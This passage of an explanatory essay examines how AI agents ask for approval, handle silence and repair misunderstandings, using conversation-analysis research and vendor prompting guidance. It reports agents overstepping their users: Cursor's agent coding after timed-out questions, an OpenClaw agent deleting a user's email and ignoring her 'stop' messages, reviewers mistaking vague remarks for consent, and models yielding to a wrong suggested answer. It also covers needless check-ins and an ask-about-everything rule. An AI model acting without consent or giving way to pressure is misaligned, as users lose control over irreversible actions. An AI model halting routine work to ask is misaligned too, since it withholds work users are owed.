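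Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a worse fault, because when a question went unanswered for long enough, the agent could receive the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have". One user tested this by leaving eight sets of questions open, and reported in *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* that all eight came back as skipped, after delays ranging from 18 minutes to more than three hours. On another occasion, questions came back as skipped while the user was typing an answer.

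Cursor's staff traced the fault to dropped connections. When a connection failed, the software recorded an empty answer and reported it as a skip. Claude Code's model at least received a message that nobody had responded. Cursor's agent received the same message as when a user really declined to answer, so even a careful model could not have determined from it that it should wait.

The consequences were sometimes significant. In a report from early 2026, *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, the agent asked questions about a plan and started writing code when the questions timed out. Staff told another user in June that they had removed the automatic skip, but the user tried three more times and the agent skipped the question each time (*askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*). According to staff, the agent has waited for a reply since version 3.10.

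### What a yes is worth

The question "Shall I pay the deposit?" invites a yes. In conversation, refusing usually takes some effort, as it did for Bea, while accepting can take one word. A bare yes therefore partly reflects how the other person asked.

People probably worry less about offending software than about offending Rose, but an approval prompt still encourages them to say yes, because refusing stops the work and leaves them to figure out what happens next. Buttons also remove information. Of the 123 acceptances in the telephone calls, 36 were hedged, and an "approve" button would have recorded each of those 36 as a plain yes.

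Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports 97%. Anthropic attributes much of the high acceptance rate to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

The acceptance rate is weak evidence for that explanation. Most actions a programming agent proposes are harmless, and a careful reviewer would also approve most of them. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI had a separate AI agent review the actions that would otherwise have needed a person's approval, and it approved about 99% of them.

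In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

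The testers worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, so people may do better on their own projects. Anthropic also had a product to justify, since it used the same article to announce an automatic reviewer that would replace most of these prompts. That reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over the session, because the stakes were as low at the start as at the end. The decline suggests that each routine prompt makes the next approval a little less meaningful.

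People respond differently when they have something to think about. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A plan is very different from a single command, and rejecting one may often just mean asking for changes. But the same users do say no when the agent gives them a whole course of action to judge.

Many users also approve actions in advance to avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which amounts to allowing nearly everything. They also consider it a risk that people approve commands they don't understand.

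Both companies responded by asking users for approval less often. OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, stops for a person about 200 times less often than manual approval does. When Auto-review refuses an action, Codex finds an acceptable alternative more than half the time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company's equivalent, auto mode, began as a research preview in March. In August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

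The hard part for an automatic reviewer is determining what the user has consented to. Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as broader consent than it was. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls such statements "approval-shaped evidence". Similarly, agreeing to a refundable deposit at one restaurant does not cover a non-refundable deposit at another.

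### Wording the deposit question

The agent can make it easier to say no by changing how it asks. The comparison below is an inference from the research on preference, which did not test questions from agents.

| Wording | What the user has to do to refuse |
|---|---|
| "Shall I pay the deposit?" | Say no, without knowing what happens to the dinner |
| "I'll pay the deposit unless you object." | See the message in time and object |
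| "You wouldn't want to pay a non-refundable deposit, would you?" | Agree with the agent |
| "The best venue wants a non-refundable deposit. The second-best doesn't. Which should I book?" | Name the second venue |

The first wording favours a yes, as usual, and leaves out the most important fact. With the second, the agent pays if the user doesn't reply, which is the same fault as in the 60-second timer. The third makes refusing easy, like "Nothing special?" in the example about the cook. But now a bare "no" is weak evidence of what the user wants, and they may lose a venue they would have been glad to pay for.

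The fourth is the best of these. Either answer picks a venue, so the user can turn down the deposit in a word or two without giving a reason or leaving the team without a dinner. It works only if the second venue is a real option and the agent describes both fairly. If there is no second venue, the agent can offer to pay or to keep looking. It should also give the amount and say that it won't pay until the user replies. The user then knows that not replying won't spend any money, though it may lose the table.

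It helps to let the user type an answer as well as pick one. The questions in the Codex test version include an editable "Other" choice, where a user could add a condition that an "approve" button can't record, such as "only if it's under £200".

The agent should also separate the deposit question from routine prompts. If it has already asked permission to open each restaurant's website, the user may approve the deposit out of habit.

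A user who types yes may still be reluctant. In one of the calls that Kendrick and Torreira analysed, Emma offers to come and help with some bookkeeping after lunch, and Margy answers, after a pause, "Well... okay". Emma doesn't treat this as settled and asks whether the work has to be done now. If the user answers the deposit question with "well, okay, I suppose", the agent could ask whether they would rather it looked for somewhere without a deposit.

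## Repair, and how to ask when something is unclear

Parts of the venue request were unclear before the deposit came up. The user asked for Friday, which could mean this week or next, and for about 20 people, though restaurants usually want an exact number. An agent could stop to ask about both, or guess and carry on. People routinely settle small uncertainties like these in conversation through repair, usually within seconds.

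### Who signals trouble and who fixes it

Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks gave the standard description of repair in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), based on a large collection of recordings. They preferred the word "repair" to "correction" because often there is no mistake to correct. For example, a speaker who pauses to search for a name is doing repair but hasn't said anything wrong. Many audible mistakes also go unrepaired.

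They separated two jobs. Somebody has to signal that there is trouble, and somebody has to fix it, and one person need not do both. All four combinations occur in their recordings:

| Who signals the trouble | Who fixes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker | The speaker | Someone says "this year", then "I mean this quarter" |
| A listener | The speaker | Dan says Al is here, Roger asks "He is?", and Dan says "Well he was" |
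| The speaker | A listener | Someone can't recall Mr Watts's first name, and a listener supplies "Dan Watts" |
| A listener | A listener | Someone says they were "playing around", and a listener says "fooling around" |

Speakers correct themselves far more often than others correct them. Schegloff and colleagues attribute this partly to the speaker having the first chance to make a repair. The speaker can start one during the turn or in the brief moment after it. Listeners get their chance in the next turn, and the speaker gets another in the turn after that. Listeners also wait before starting a repair. In one recording of children playing tag, Steven counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten", and Susan lets him reach ten before she questions the eleven. Adults often pause slightly longer before responding, which gives the speaker more time to notice the mistake.

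When listeners do step in, they usually just point to the trouble and let the speaker fix it. For example, Ken mentions "that waiter over there", Al asks "Wait-er?", and Ken says "Waitress, sorry". Al answers that this is better, so he evidently already knew the right word. People who offer a correction tend to hedge it, as in "Quail, I think".

The preference for self-correction implies that an agent should fix its own mistakes but let the user fix theirs. If the agent notices that it has been searching for tables on Thursday when the user asked for Friday, it should switch to Friday without troubling the user. If the user has asked for "Friday the 13th" and the 13th is a Saturday, the agent should point this out and let the user choose, rather than silently correct the request by picking one of the two.

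### When the reply reveals the misunderstanding

Sometimes neither person notices the trouble until the listener has replied. The first speaker can then see from the reply that the listener has misunderstood, and can correct the misunderstanding. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, calls this third position repair because it follows the unclear turn and the mistaken reply.

In one of his recordings, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. The engineer says "Most of 'em" and starts pointing. The press officer explains that she means the roads, not the shelters. The engineer says "Oh!" and, after a long pause, begins again with the roads.

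In these repairs, the speaker typically opens with "no", may reject the wrong reading ("I don't mean the shelters"), and gives the right one after "I mean". Schegloff reads the "no" as starting a repair rather than disagreeing with the reply. It sets the mistaken reply aside so that the other person can respond to the original turn again.

The person who misunderstood may also be the one to realise it. A visiting researcher asks a receptionist whether she has a calendar. She says yes and reaches for the one on her desk. He asks if she has one that hangs on the wall, and she says "Oh, you want one." Schegloff found only a handful of repairs this late, because people had usually caught the trouble sooner. After this point, conversation has no regular place for catching a misunderstanding, though it may surface if the subject comes up again.

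People also notice misunderstandings and let them pass. In a call between two sisters, Betty asks whether Ann's husband had gone golfing, and Ann answers as if the question were about her own health. Betty sympathises and then asks about the husband again, as though for the first time. Schegloff points out that someone who lets a misunderstanding pass may appear to have endorsed it.

An agent can't rely on its user to catch its mistakes. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites a 2016 study in which Corti and Gillespie found that people start repair less often when they know they are addressing an artificial agent. Users also can't correct an interpretation they haven't seen. If an agent takes "Friday" to mean this week, spends an hour searching, and first mentions the date in its final report, the user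 can't say "no, I mean next Friday" until after the booking.

### From "huh?" to a specific guess

Listeners can signal trouble more or less precisely. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) compared how listeners do this in 12 languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Siwu from Ghana and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of informal conversation between family and friends, listeners started repair 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes.

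The same three forms made up about 92% of cases:

- An open request, such as "Huh?", shows that there is trouble but not where.
- A restricted request, such as "Who?", picks out the part that needs repair.
- A candidate understanding, such as "She had a boy?", offers an interpretation for the speaker to confirm or correct.

People tended to use the most specific form of request they could. In ordinary conditions, a listener had an estimated 39% chance of choosing an open request. The chance rose to 78% when there was noise, and to 76% when people had talked over each other or the listener was busy with something else. If an open request didn't solve the problem, the chance that the next attempt was also open fell to about 17%.

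Dingemanse and colleagues see an element of altruism in this. Saying "Huh?" takes the listener almost no effort, but the speaker usually has to repeat the whole turn. A candidate understanding takes the listener more work to produce, but the speaker may only need to say "yeah". On average, the two turns of a repair together were about as long as the single turn they fixed.

One of the 1977 recordings contains a problem similar to the one with Friday. A visitor says they are staying until Monday. The listener begins to repeat this, "Til-", then breaks off and says "oh you mean like a week from tomorrow", and the visitor says yes. The listener dropped the less specific form once they could offer a complete interpretation.

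The case for being specific seems even stronger for an agent than for a person, because an agent can usually do the extra work in seconds, while the user has to stop doing something else to answer. But a hurried user may confirm a wrong guess without thinking, so if two readings are about equally likely, the agent should name both, as in "Friday the 12th or the 19th?"

### A procedure for agents

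These findings suggest an order of steps an agent could follow when something is unclear. The order is an inference, because the research is on conversations between people.

1. Look for the answer in the material the agent can already consult.
2. If doubt remains, offer the likeliest interpretation and let the user confirm or correct it.
3. Ask an open question only if no interpretation is good enough to offer.

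Two findings about listeners support the first step. Schegloff and colleagues observed that a listener who understands a turn well enough to correct it normally skips the correction and replies. Kendrick (2015) measured the unusually long gaps before listeners start repair, and argued that listeners use some of that time to try to recognise what they have just heard. People try to work out what was meant before they ask, and an agent has more places to look, such as the user's calendar and earlier messages. The step doesn't follow from the preference for self-correction, because the "self" in that research is the person who produced the unclear words, which here means the user.

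A calendar can settle which Friday the user meant, but it can't give the agent permission to spend money.

The agent and the user share the work in the second step. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment by Foosherian and colleagues on how conversational agents should recover from breakdowns. Users most liked it when both sides adapted to each other, less when only the agent adapted, and least when they had to do all the adapting themselves. The experiment was about learning each other's phrasing, so it supports using candidate understandings only indirectly.

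An agent should seldom need the third step. People mostly say "huh?" when noise or distraction kept them from taking in the words, which rarely happens with typed text. An open question makes sense when a message breaks off halfway or refers to an attachment the user forgot to include. Even then, the agent can say which part it received.

Suppose the user sent the venue request on Wednesday 10 June. If the agent checks the calendar and finds a team dinner pencilled in for the 19th, it knows which Friday the user means. If the calendar is empty, "Friday" most naturally means this week, although two days is short notice for a dinner of 20. The agent can start searching for that date because a search commits nobody to anything. It should tell the user straight away, in an update that doesn't end its turn: "Looking for a table on Friday 12 June."

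A user who asks an agent to book a room for "about 20" people probably says "about" because they don't know who is coming, so asking for an exact number would only return the problem to them. The agent can look for rooms that hold up to 24 and tell the user it is doing so. If a venue charges for every place on the booking, the exact number starts to matter, and the agent can suggest one: "They charge for each place we reserve. Shall I make it 20?"

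The early update about the date matters because the later a misunderstanding is corrected, the more work or money it wastes. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) lists a preference for early over late repair among the findings of conversation analysis. The user can correct "Friday 12 June" in a few seconds at the start. An hour later, the same correction means a search has been wasted, and after payment the user may lose the deposit.

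An agent also needs a rule for when the user steps in with "no" or "stop". Kendrick argues that when listeners start repair, their turns take priority over other turns. Treating "stop" as repair leads to the right behaviour, even though it is an instruction and may not be repair at all, since the user may just have changed their mind. The agent halts without finishing its current step, reports what it has and hasn't done, and waits. It shouldn't guess what was wrong and start again on its own.

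"No" needs more careful reading, because it can answer a question as well as introduce a correction. In one of Schegloff's examples, a guest in a business suit jokingly asks his host "Don't you recognize my uniform?", and she replies "Yes. No, I meant Frieda". She puts the "yes" first so that her "no" won't sound like the answer. Users typing in a hurry won't always be so careful. If the agent has asked whether to pay the deposit and the user writes "no, the 19th", the user is correcting the date and hasn't yet decided about the deposit.

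### How language models respond to a challenge

*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, April 2026) tests how five language models handle repair, using 2,511 mathematics problems that have an answer and 2,600 that don't. In one of the impossible problems, Faye lays out 16 rows with minus six crayons in each, and the model has to say how many crayons she has. Claude answered minus 96. A reply to an impossible problem counted as right if the model gave no number and made clear that it couldn't give an answer.

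After each answer, the researchers challenged the model by asking "Are you sure?", asking whether it was sure that its particular answer was correct, or asking "Shouldn't it be 36?" They picked 36 because it wasn't the answer to any of the solvable problems, so the suggestion was always wrong.

| Model | Solvable problems right at first | Impossible problems right at first | Right answers to solvable problems kept when challenged | Wrong answers to impossible problems kept when challenged |
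|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 99% or more | 73–77% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 97–100% | 77–92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 98% | 43–48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 95% | 18% | 57–69% | 44–51% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 40% | 63–92% | About 40% after either "Are you sure" question |

The models seldom signalled trouble when they should have. All five gave a wrong reply to more than half of the impossible problems, though the share of those replies that mentioned something odd ranged from 42% for Phi-4 to 70% for Claude. Lachenmaier and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which models' clarifying questions were often generic and poorly matched to what was unclear.

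GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept their answers whether right or wrong, correcting only about 5 to 10% of the wrong ones. DeepSeek's model changed its answers much more readily. It corrected 62 to 70% of its wrong answers to solvable problems, but also abandoned a large share of its right ones. Claude kept its right answers to solvable problems, but on impossible ones it gave the suggested answer of 36 in 1,127 cases. When the researchers suggested 36, Claude corrected only 13% of its wrong answers to impossible problems, compared with at least 34% after the other two challenges.

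The paper's figures for Mistral and DeepSeek are inconsistent. The rates at which the two models kept right answers imply that each still had about 60% of the solvable problems right after the challenge, but the appendix gives 40% and 37%. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may do better or fail differently.

The design also limits what the study can establish about stubbornness, because none of the three challenges contained the right answer. GPT-4o and Phi-4 failed to find their mistakes when questioned, but they were never offered a correct solution to reject. Still, users often object by asking "Are you sure?", and an agent that merely repeats itself in response isn't much help.

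Agents also face corrections about what the user meant, which the maths problems didn't include. In those problems, the model should check whether 36 is right and keep its answer if it is. When a user says "I meant next Friday", the agent should accept the correction at once, because the user is the authority on what they meant. But if the user writes "Shouldn't the deposit be refundable?", the agent should reread the venue's terms and report them accurately, even if the user won't like the answer.

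### Corrections that the agent never sees

A deployed agent can also fail at repair because the correction doesn't reach it. Moltbook, a Reddit-style platform restricted to AI agents, launched in January 2026 (*The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, 2026). In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared about three weeks of Moltbook discussions with discussions on similar topics in five Reddit communities, mostly from before language models were common. They looked for comments that challenged an earlier comment, for example by asking for a source. The challenged commenter returned to the discussion in 40.9% of cases on Reddit and 1.2% on Moltbook.

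These figures probably overstate the gap. A language model judged only 22% of the keyword search's results on Moltbook to be real challenges, against 66% on Reddit. Correcting for this shrinks the difference in how often challenges got a reply from about 33-fold to about 11-fold. Moltbook was also brand new, and comments of any kind got far fewer replies there.

An accompanying experiment helps identify the cause. Zhang and colleagues generated 48,000 responses from four models, varying whether the model could see the challenge, whether it received a notification, and whether it could take more than one turn. Seeing the challenge generally made the most difference. GPT-5.4 used the language of repair in 40.9% of cases when it could see the challenge and in 7.8% when it saw no text. The rate was 7.3% when it saw a harmless comment of the same length, so it was responding to the disagreement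 and not just to having more to read.

A forum has no user waiting for a result, so these rates don't carry over to an agent booking a venue, but the finding about visibility probably does. If the user types "stop" during a long turn and the harness passes the message to the model only after the turn ends, the model can't give it priority, however well its developers trained it. Summer Yue's messages from her phone had no effect on OpenClaw, and she had to shut it down at the computer. A "stop" should therefore halt the agent's tools directly, without depending on the model to read it and agree.

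### What repair can't undo

Late repair works in conversation because people can usually replace one reply with another. The engineer who pointed at the wrong things lost a few seconds and started again with the roads. An agent that has booked a restaurant for the wrong Friday can do much the same if cancellation is free, by cancelling and booking again, but it can't recover a non-refundable deposit that way.

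The repair norms therefore need a separate rule for irreversible acts. Before doing anything it can't undo, an agent should state the understanding it is about to act on and wait for the user to confirm it. The user can then say "no, I mean..." before the act instead of after it. This rule doesn't come from conversation analysis, because people repair a misheard name and a misheard dosage in much the same ways, and research on repair doesn't rank problems by the damage they could do.

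Many acts can be repaired only partly or only for a limited time. If the venue allows free cancellation until noon on Thursday, the agent should report the booking promptly and mention the deadline. If the agent has emailed 20 colleagues the wrong date, it can send a correction, but some of them may already have changed their plans. The agent should therefore treat such an email as irreversible and check the date before sending it.

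Passing work along a chain can also prevent repair. Abbaschian imagines a head of state whose AI assistant turns a vague instruction into a letter, which a ministry's own assistant reads as an order. Nobody along the way has a chance to ask what the head of state meant. The same could happen on a smaller scale with the dinner. If the booking agent hands the payment to a second agent with the instruction "pay for Friday 12 June", the second agent can't know that the date was a guess. The first agent should settle the date before handing over, or tell the second agent that it is uncertain.

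For the deposit, the agent can include the date and headcount in the question it has to ask anyway: "The best venue has a table for 20 on Friday 12 June, but wants a non-refundable deposit of £200. The second-best doesn't. Which should I book?" Confirming these details wasn't worth a separate interruption while the agent was only searching, but a mistake in either could now lose the user the deposit. If the user replies "the first one, but I meant the 19th", the agent should check whether the venue is free on the 19th on the same terms before paying, and ask again if not.

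## The view that a delegated task should run until it is done

Every question an agent asks takes some of the user's attention, and people delegate tasks largely to save attention. Many developers conclude that an agent should work until the task is done and hand back control early only when it has no good alternative.

Some questions plainly aren't worth interrupting the user for. Cat Wu, one of the people behind Anthropic's programming agent, told Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that users really dislike it when Claude Code finishes two parts of a five-part job and asks whether to continue. Conversational norms also support continuing without asking, because the request for five parts is still open and the user doesn't owe a response.

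An early question can also waste far more time than a wrong guess. Suppose a user starts a job at ten in the evening, the agent stops ten minutes later to ask something, and the user sees the question at eight the next morning. The question has delayed the job by nearly ten hours. If the agent had guessed, with a 30% chance of having to redo two hours of work, the expected delay would have been 36 minutes. These numbers are invented, but in this example even a wrong guess would have lost only two hours. Asking is faster if the user is at the keyboard and would answer within a minute.

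Guessing takes even less of the user's effort if the agent can undo its choice and tells the user what it assumed. A user who finds one wrong assumption in a list of ten has to make one correction, but would have had to answer ten questions if the agent had asked each time.

### OpenAI's advice to developers

OpenAI has given developers advice of this kind since at least April 2025. *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (MacCallum and Lee, 2025) recommended three reminders for any agent's standing instructions. The first was to keep going until the query was completely resolved "before ending your turn and yielding back to the user". The others were to look things up with tools instead of guessing and, optionally, to plan before each tool call and reflect on the result.

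With these reminders, OpenAI's internal score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software, rose by close to 20%. This is good evidence that the model had been stopping too soon on such tasks, but poor evidence that users want fewer questions, because no user takes part in the test and an agent gets no credit for stopping to ask a sensible question. The figure covers all three reminders, so the share due to persistence is unknown.

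OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, the version on the company's developer site, includes a sample run in which the whole bug report is "Bug: Typerror...". The model replies that this is too vague to start debugging, lists the information it needs, and begins searching the project's files for it. But MacCallum and Lee warned that a model told to use a tool before every reply may make up the tool's inputs when it lacks information. They suggested adding an instruction to ask the user for what is missing.

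OpenAI took this view furthest with GPT-5, in August 2025. For developers who wanted more autonomy and fewer clarifying questions, its *GPT 5 prompting guide* offered a prompt with the line "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". The model should work out the most reasonable approach and continue. *Prompting tips for coding with GPT-5* also requires the agent to document its assumptions for the user afterwards. Both texts set limits on this autonomy. The tips advise developers to specify when the agent should check in, and the guide advises them to state stopping conditions and separate safe actions from unsafe ones (OpenAI, 2025).

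OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (November 2025) contains two sample prompts that are hard to reconcile. In the first, for programming agents, the model should "be extremely biased for action". If the user asks "should we do x?" and the model's answer is yes, it should go ahead and do x. In the second, for a restaurant-booking tool, the model must ask for a missing name or time rather than guess it.

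OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. A likely reason is that a programming agent can usually reverse a change to a file, while an agent can't find out through research what time someone wants to eat. The first prompt would be a bad one for the team dinner, because a user who asks "should we go for the one with the deposit?" has asked for an answer and would be surprised to learn that the agent had booked the restaurant and paid the deposit.

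Other companies made different choices. nilenso's *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* (2026) compared the standing instructions of several programming agents in February. OpenAI instructed some of the models in Codex to keep going until they had handled the whole task, even when tool calls failed, and Cursor's instructions were similar. Anthropic encouraged Claude Code to ask the user to clarify instructions, confirm assumptions and make decisions. Google instructed Gemini CLI to confirm before going well beyond the request in interactive sessions, and to avoid asking the user for anything in non-interactive ones. nilenso mostly inferred behaviour from the wording of the instructions, but did see Claude Code behave differently when run with Codex's instructions.

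OpenAI's current guidance leaves more room for stopping than the GPT-5 prompt did. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI shows developers how to reduce this. Under one sample prompt, if the model is about to end its turn with a plan, a suggestion or a request for a routine decision, it should take the step itself, provided it has authorisation, and flag any assumptions. It should stop to clarify only in four cases:

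- The scope of the task has changed significantly.
- Something concrete is blocking the work.
- There is a decision that the user needs to resolve.
- The next action is irreversible or destructive.

The third condition is the hardest to apply because it reserves some decisions for the user without specifying which. The wording of the request helps show which ones, since "book it" doesn't cover a large cost the user hasn't heard about. Developers can specify which other decisions need the user's input, as OpenAI advises. They should also check which sample prompt they copy, because another one in the same OpenAI guide makes an exception only for steps that are clearly destructive or irreversible.

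### The "operating autonomously" instruction

In *Proceed Without Asking*, published in July 2026, a Claude Code user named Milco described a week of growing frustration with an agent that kept starting work nobody had approved. When Milco looked into the cause, the agent produced a paragraph from its standing instructions that went beyond encouraging persistence. It began "You are operating autonomously". According to the paragraph, the user was not watching and "cannot answer questions mid-task", so asking "Shall I...?" would block the work. The agent was to proceed with reversible actions that followed from the original request, and stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope that the user had to decide.

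Milco objected that this was false. Milco was watching, could answer at any moment, and had Claude Code in manual mode by default.

The instruction appeared only in some configurations. Milco found the text in two places in the Claude Code program but couldn't determine what made the software include it. On Milco's work account, the agent denied having the instruction, which is weak evidence that it was absent, because models can be wrong about their own instructions. Milco guessed that Anthropic was withholding it from business accounts or testing it on a subset of users.

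The text itself is genuine, because Anthropic also publishes it for developers. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* offers a close variant "for autonomous pipelines", for the rare cases where the model stops to ask permission although it has enough to go on. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* has the same paragraph that Milco found and recommends it for complex work that runs without the user. According to Anthropic, having to reply "go ahead" suits people working alongside the agent but keeps the model from using its full ability on long tasks.

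In those settings the opening sentence is true. Anthropic adds that it "carries much of the effect" and that developers should keep it as written. This makes sense, since a model has good reason not to ask a question if it accepts that nobody can answer. But the sentence will have much the same effect when it is false, and the model may be unable to tell.

Anthropic also warns that the paragraph can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. Developers can add a list of the confirmations their product needs after it. The published version has a further exception under which the agent should report its assessment and stop if the user is describing a problem, asking a question or thinking out loud. Under OpenAI's GPT-5.1 prompt, the agent should do the opposite when a user asks "should we do x?"

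In her interview with Willison, Wu sensibly advised softening an instruction until it is completely accurate, because the model receives it every time. A claim that the user is away meets that standard only if the software omits it whenever the user is present.

Milco's replacement goes too far in the other direction. It requires the agent to ask the user about every technical decision that has more than one defensible answer. Programming consists largely of such decisions, so an agent that took this literally would get hardly anything done.

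Developers can also enforce persistence from outside the model. Anthropic's *Best practices* describes a Stop hook, a script that runs a check whenever the agent tries to end its turn and sends it back to work if the check fails. Claude Code lets the turn end anyway after the hook has blocked it eight times in a row. A Stop hook works well if it checks whether a program passes its tests. In the venue case, it could do harm if it checked whether a booking exists. An agent that had properly stopped to ask about the deposit would fail that check, and paying the deposit would be the easiest way to pass.

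### Asking without stopping

An agent can ask a question asynchronously and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer. Much of the case against questions assumes that the agent has to stop work when it asks one.

OpenAI's *Async tool calling* explains how developers can build this for GPT-6 Astra and later models. In its example, an agent is preparing a report and needs to know whether the readers are executives or engineers:

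1. The model calls a question tool and gives the question a label.
2. The application shows the question to the user. It returns nothing to the model yet, not even a note that the question is on screen, because the result of the call has to be the user's answer.
3. The model gathers facts that the report will need for either audience.
4. When it reaches a step that depends on the audience, it calls a second tool to wait.
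5. The user answers, and the application returns the answer under the identifier of the original question.

If the user dismisses the question or it times out, OpenAI advises returning an explicit no-answer result so that the model can decide how to proceed. Cursor's agent did not get such a result when a connection dropped, and was instead told that the user had chosen to skip.

The arrangement keeps the parts of an adjacency pair that matter most for consent, since an answer is still due and the user must give it. But it drops the rule that a speaker should stop after asking a question, so both parties can be active at once instead of taking turns.

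| | Ordinary question | Asynchronous question |
|---|---|---|
| After asking | The agent stops and the user has the next turn | The agent continues with independent work |
| Matching the answer to the question | By its position and content | By an identifier |
| Steps that need the answer | Wait | Wait, if the model recognises that they need it |
| While the user thinks | The situation stays much the same | The agent may have changed the situation |

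The last two rows describe new risks. The model has to judge what counts as independent work. Comparing more venues doesn't depend on the answer about the deposit, but emailing the team the address of the first venue does. And if the agent has spent an hour planning the evening around that venue by the time the user reads the question, the user may feel that the matter is already settled.

An asynchronous question also needs somewhere to appear. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* reports that OpenAI corrected the instructions for GPT-6 Astra in September so that the model would use these questions only when the question tool was available. In an automated session without the tool, the model now asks in the ordinary way. Previously, it might have sent a question that nobody would see.

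Agents without such a tool can get some of the same benefit by changing the order of their work. A second prompt in the Fable 5.1 guide has the model first do everything that doesn't depend on the answer. The model then states an assumption and continues, unless a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless. In that case, it ends its turn with the question and the progress so far, and the user who went to bed at ten would wake up to a question and most of a night's work. For very long waits, Anthropic lets developers defer a decision, so the program can shut down and resume once the user answers.

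### Is the user away, and was the choice delegated?

Someone who takes conversational norms seriously can accept nearly all of this and still object to two assumptions behind it.

Guessing comes out better in the overnight calculation only because the user was asleep, so the agent needs some evidence that the user is away before it relies on that result. People on the telephone check whether someone is there by saying "Hello", as the police officer in Schegloff's study did. An agent can check without stopping work by sending an asynchronous question, since a prompt answer shows that the user is available.

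The user can also tell the agent whether to keep working or check in. In the online discussion where Thariq apologised for Claude Code's 60-second timer, one commenter reported good results from giving the model two hours of work and telling it something like "I'm going to go make dinner". The commenter also said that asking to be kept in the loop made it more careful. Gemini CLI's two modes have a similar effect, provided the user picks the mode.

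Software that tries to detect a user's absence is less reliable. *Autonomous Mode (Proactive)*, a third-party description of Claude Code's internal instructions, describes a mode in which the agent treats the user as away whenever the terminal window is not in focus. Like the timer, this mode would misjudge a user who is looking up the answer in another window. A user who is away from the computer may also still be reachable. Wu told Willison that many people lock their screens in the evening and direct Claude Code by phone from the couch.

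The second assumption is that a reversible choice is the agent's to make. Milco writes that "reversibility confers no mandate." Suppose every suitable restaurant is full on Friday and the agent books a table for Thursday with free cancellation. The user can cancel, but never delegated the choice of day. An undo option also helps only if the user notices the problem in time, which means the user has to check the agent's work.

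This objection is right, though it doesn't fully apply to the published guidance. Anthropic requires an action to be reversible and to follow from the original request, and OpenAI makes a significant change of scope a reason to stop. Either rule would catch the move to Thursday. The objection does apply to developers who remember only the reversibility requirement. Defenders of persistence can fairly reply that people delegate many small choices without mentioning them, and that someone who asks a colleague to book a dinner, for example, doesn't expect to hear about the shape of the table.

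It is harder to agree on what an agent should do when nobody answers. OpenClaw's *Ask user* describes the question tool of the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. The model should use the tool only when blocked on a "genuinely user-owned decision", and not to ask whether it may proceed or to confirm its own plan. That limit on how often it asks is sensible, but each question expires after a set time of between 30 seconds and an hour, and the agent then continues on its best judgment. It therefore makes decisions that its instructions describe as the user's. On the conversational view, a user's silence does not give the agent the right to decide, so the agent should leave the decision open and do other work.

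### Booking the venue under each view

Both views lead to the same behaviour for most of the venue task. The agent states the date and headcount it is assuming, then searches without asking whether to start or whether it may look at a fifth restaurant.

When the agent reaches the deposit, what it does depends on which version of the persistence advice the developer used. An agent given only the GPT-5 line about never handing back under uncertainty might pay, reasoning that the user wants the best venue. Under the GPT-6.2 conditions, it should stop, because the payment is irreversible and the user hasn't decided to risk the money. Here the current advice agrees with the conversational norms.

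The persistence view is still useful as a reason to look for a way forward that the agent can undo. If the second-best venue offers free cancellation, the agent can book it straight away and write: "I've booked the second-best venue, which you can cancel free until noon on Thursday. The best one requires a non-refundable deposit of £200. Should I switch?" The user has a dinner even if the meetings last all afternoon, and still decides whether to pay the £200. An agent that only asked and waited could have lost both tables. Supporters of the conversational view would have little to object to, because "book it" covers choosing a venue within the request.

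The advantage disappears if the user is at the keyboard. The agent can then ask which venue to book and get an answer in seconds, instead of making a reservation it may have to cancel.

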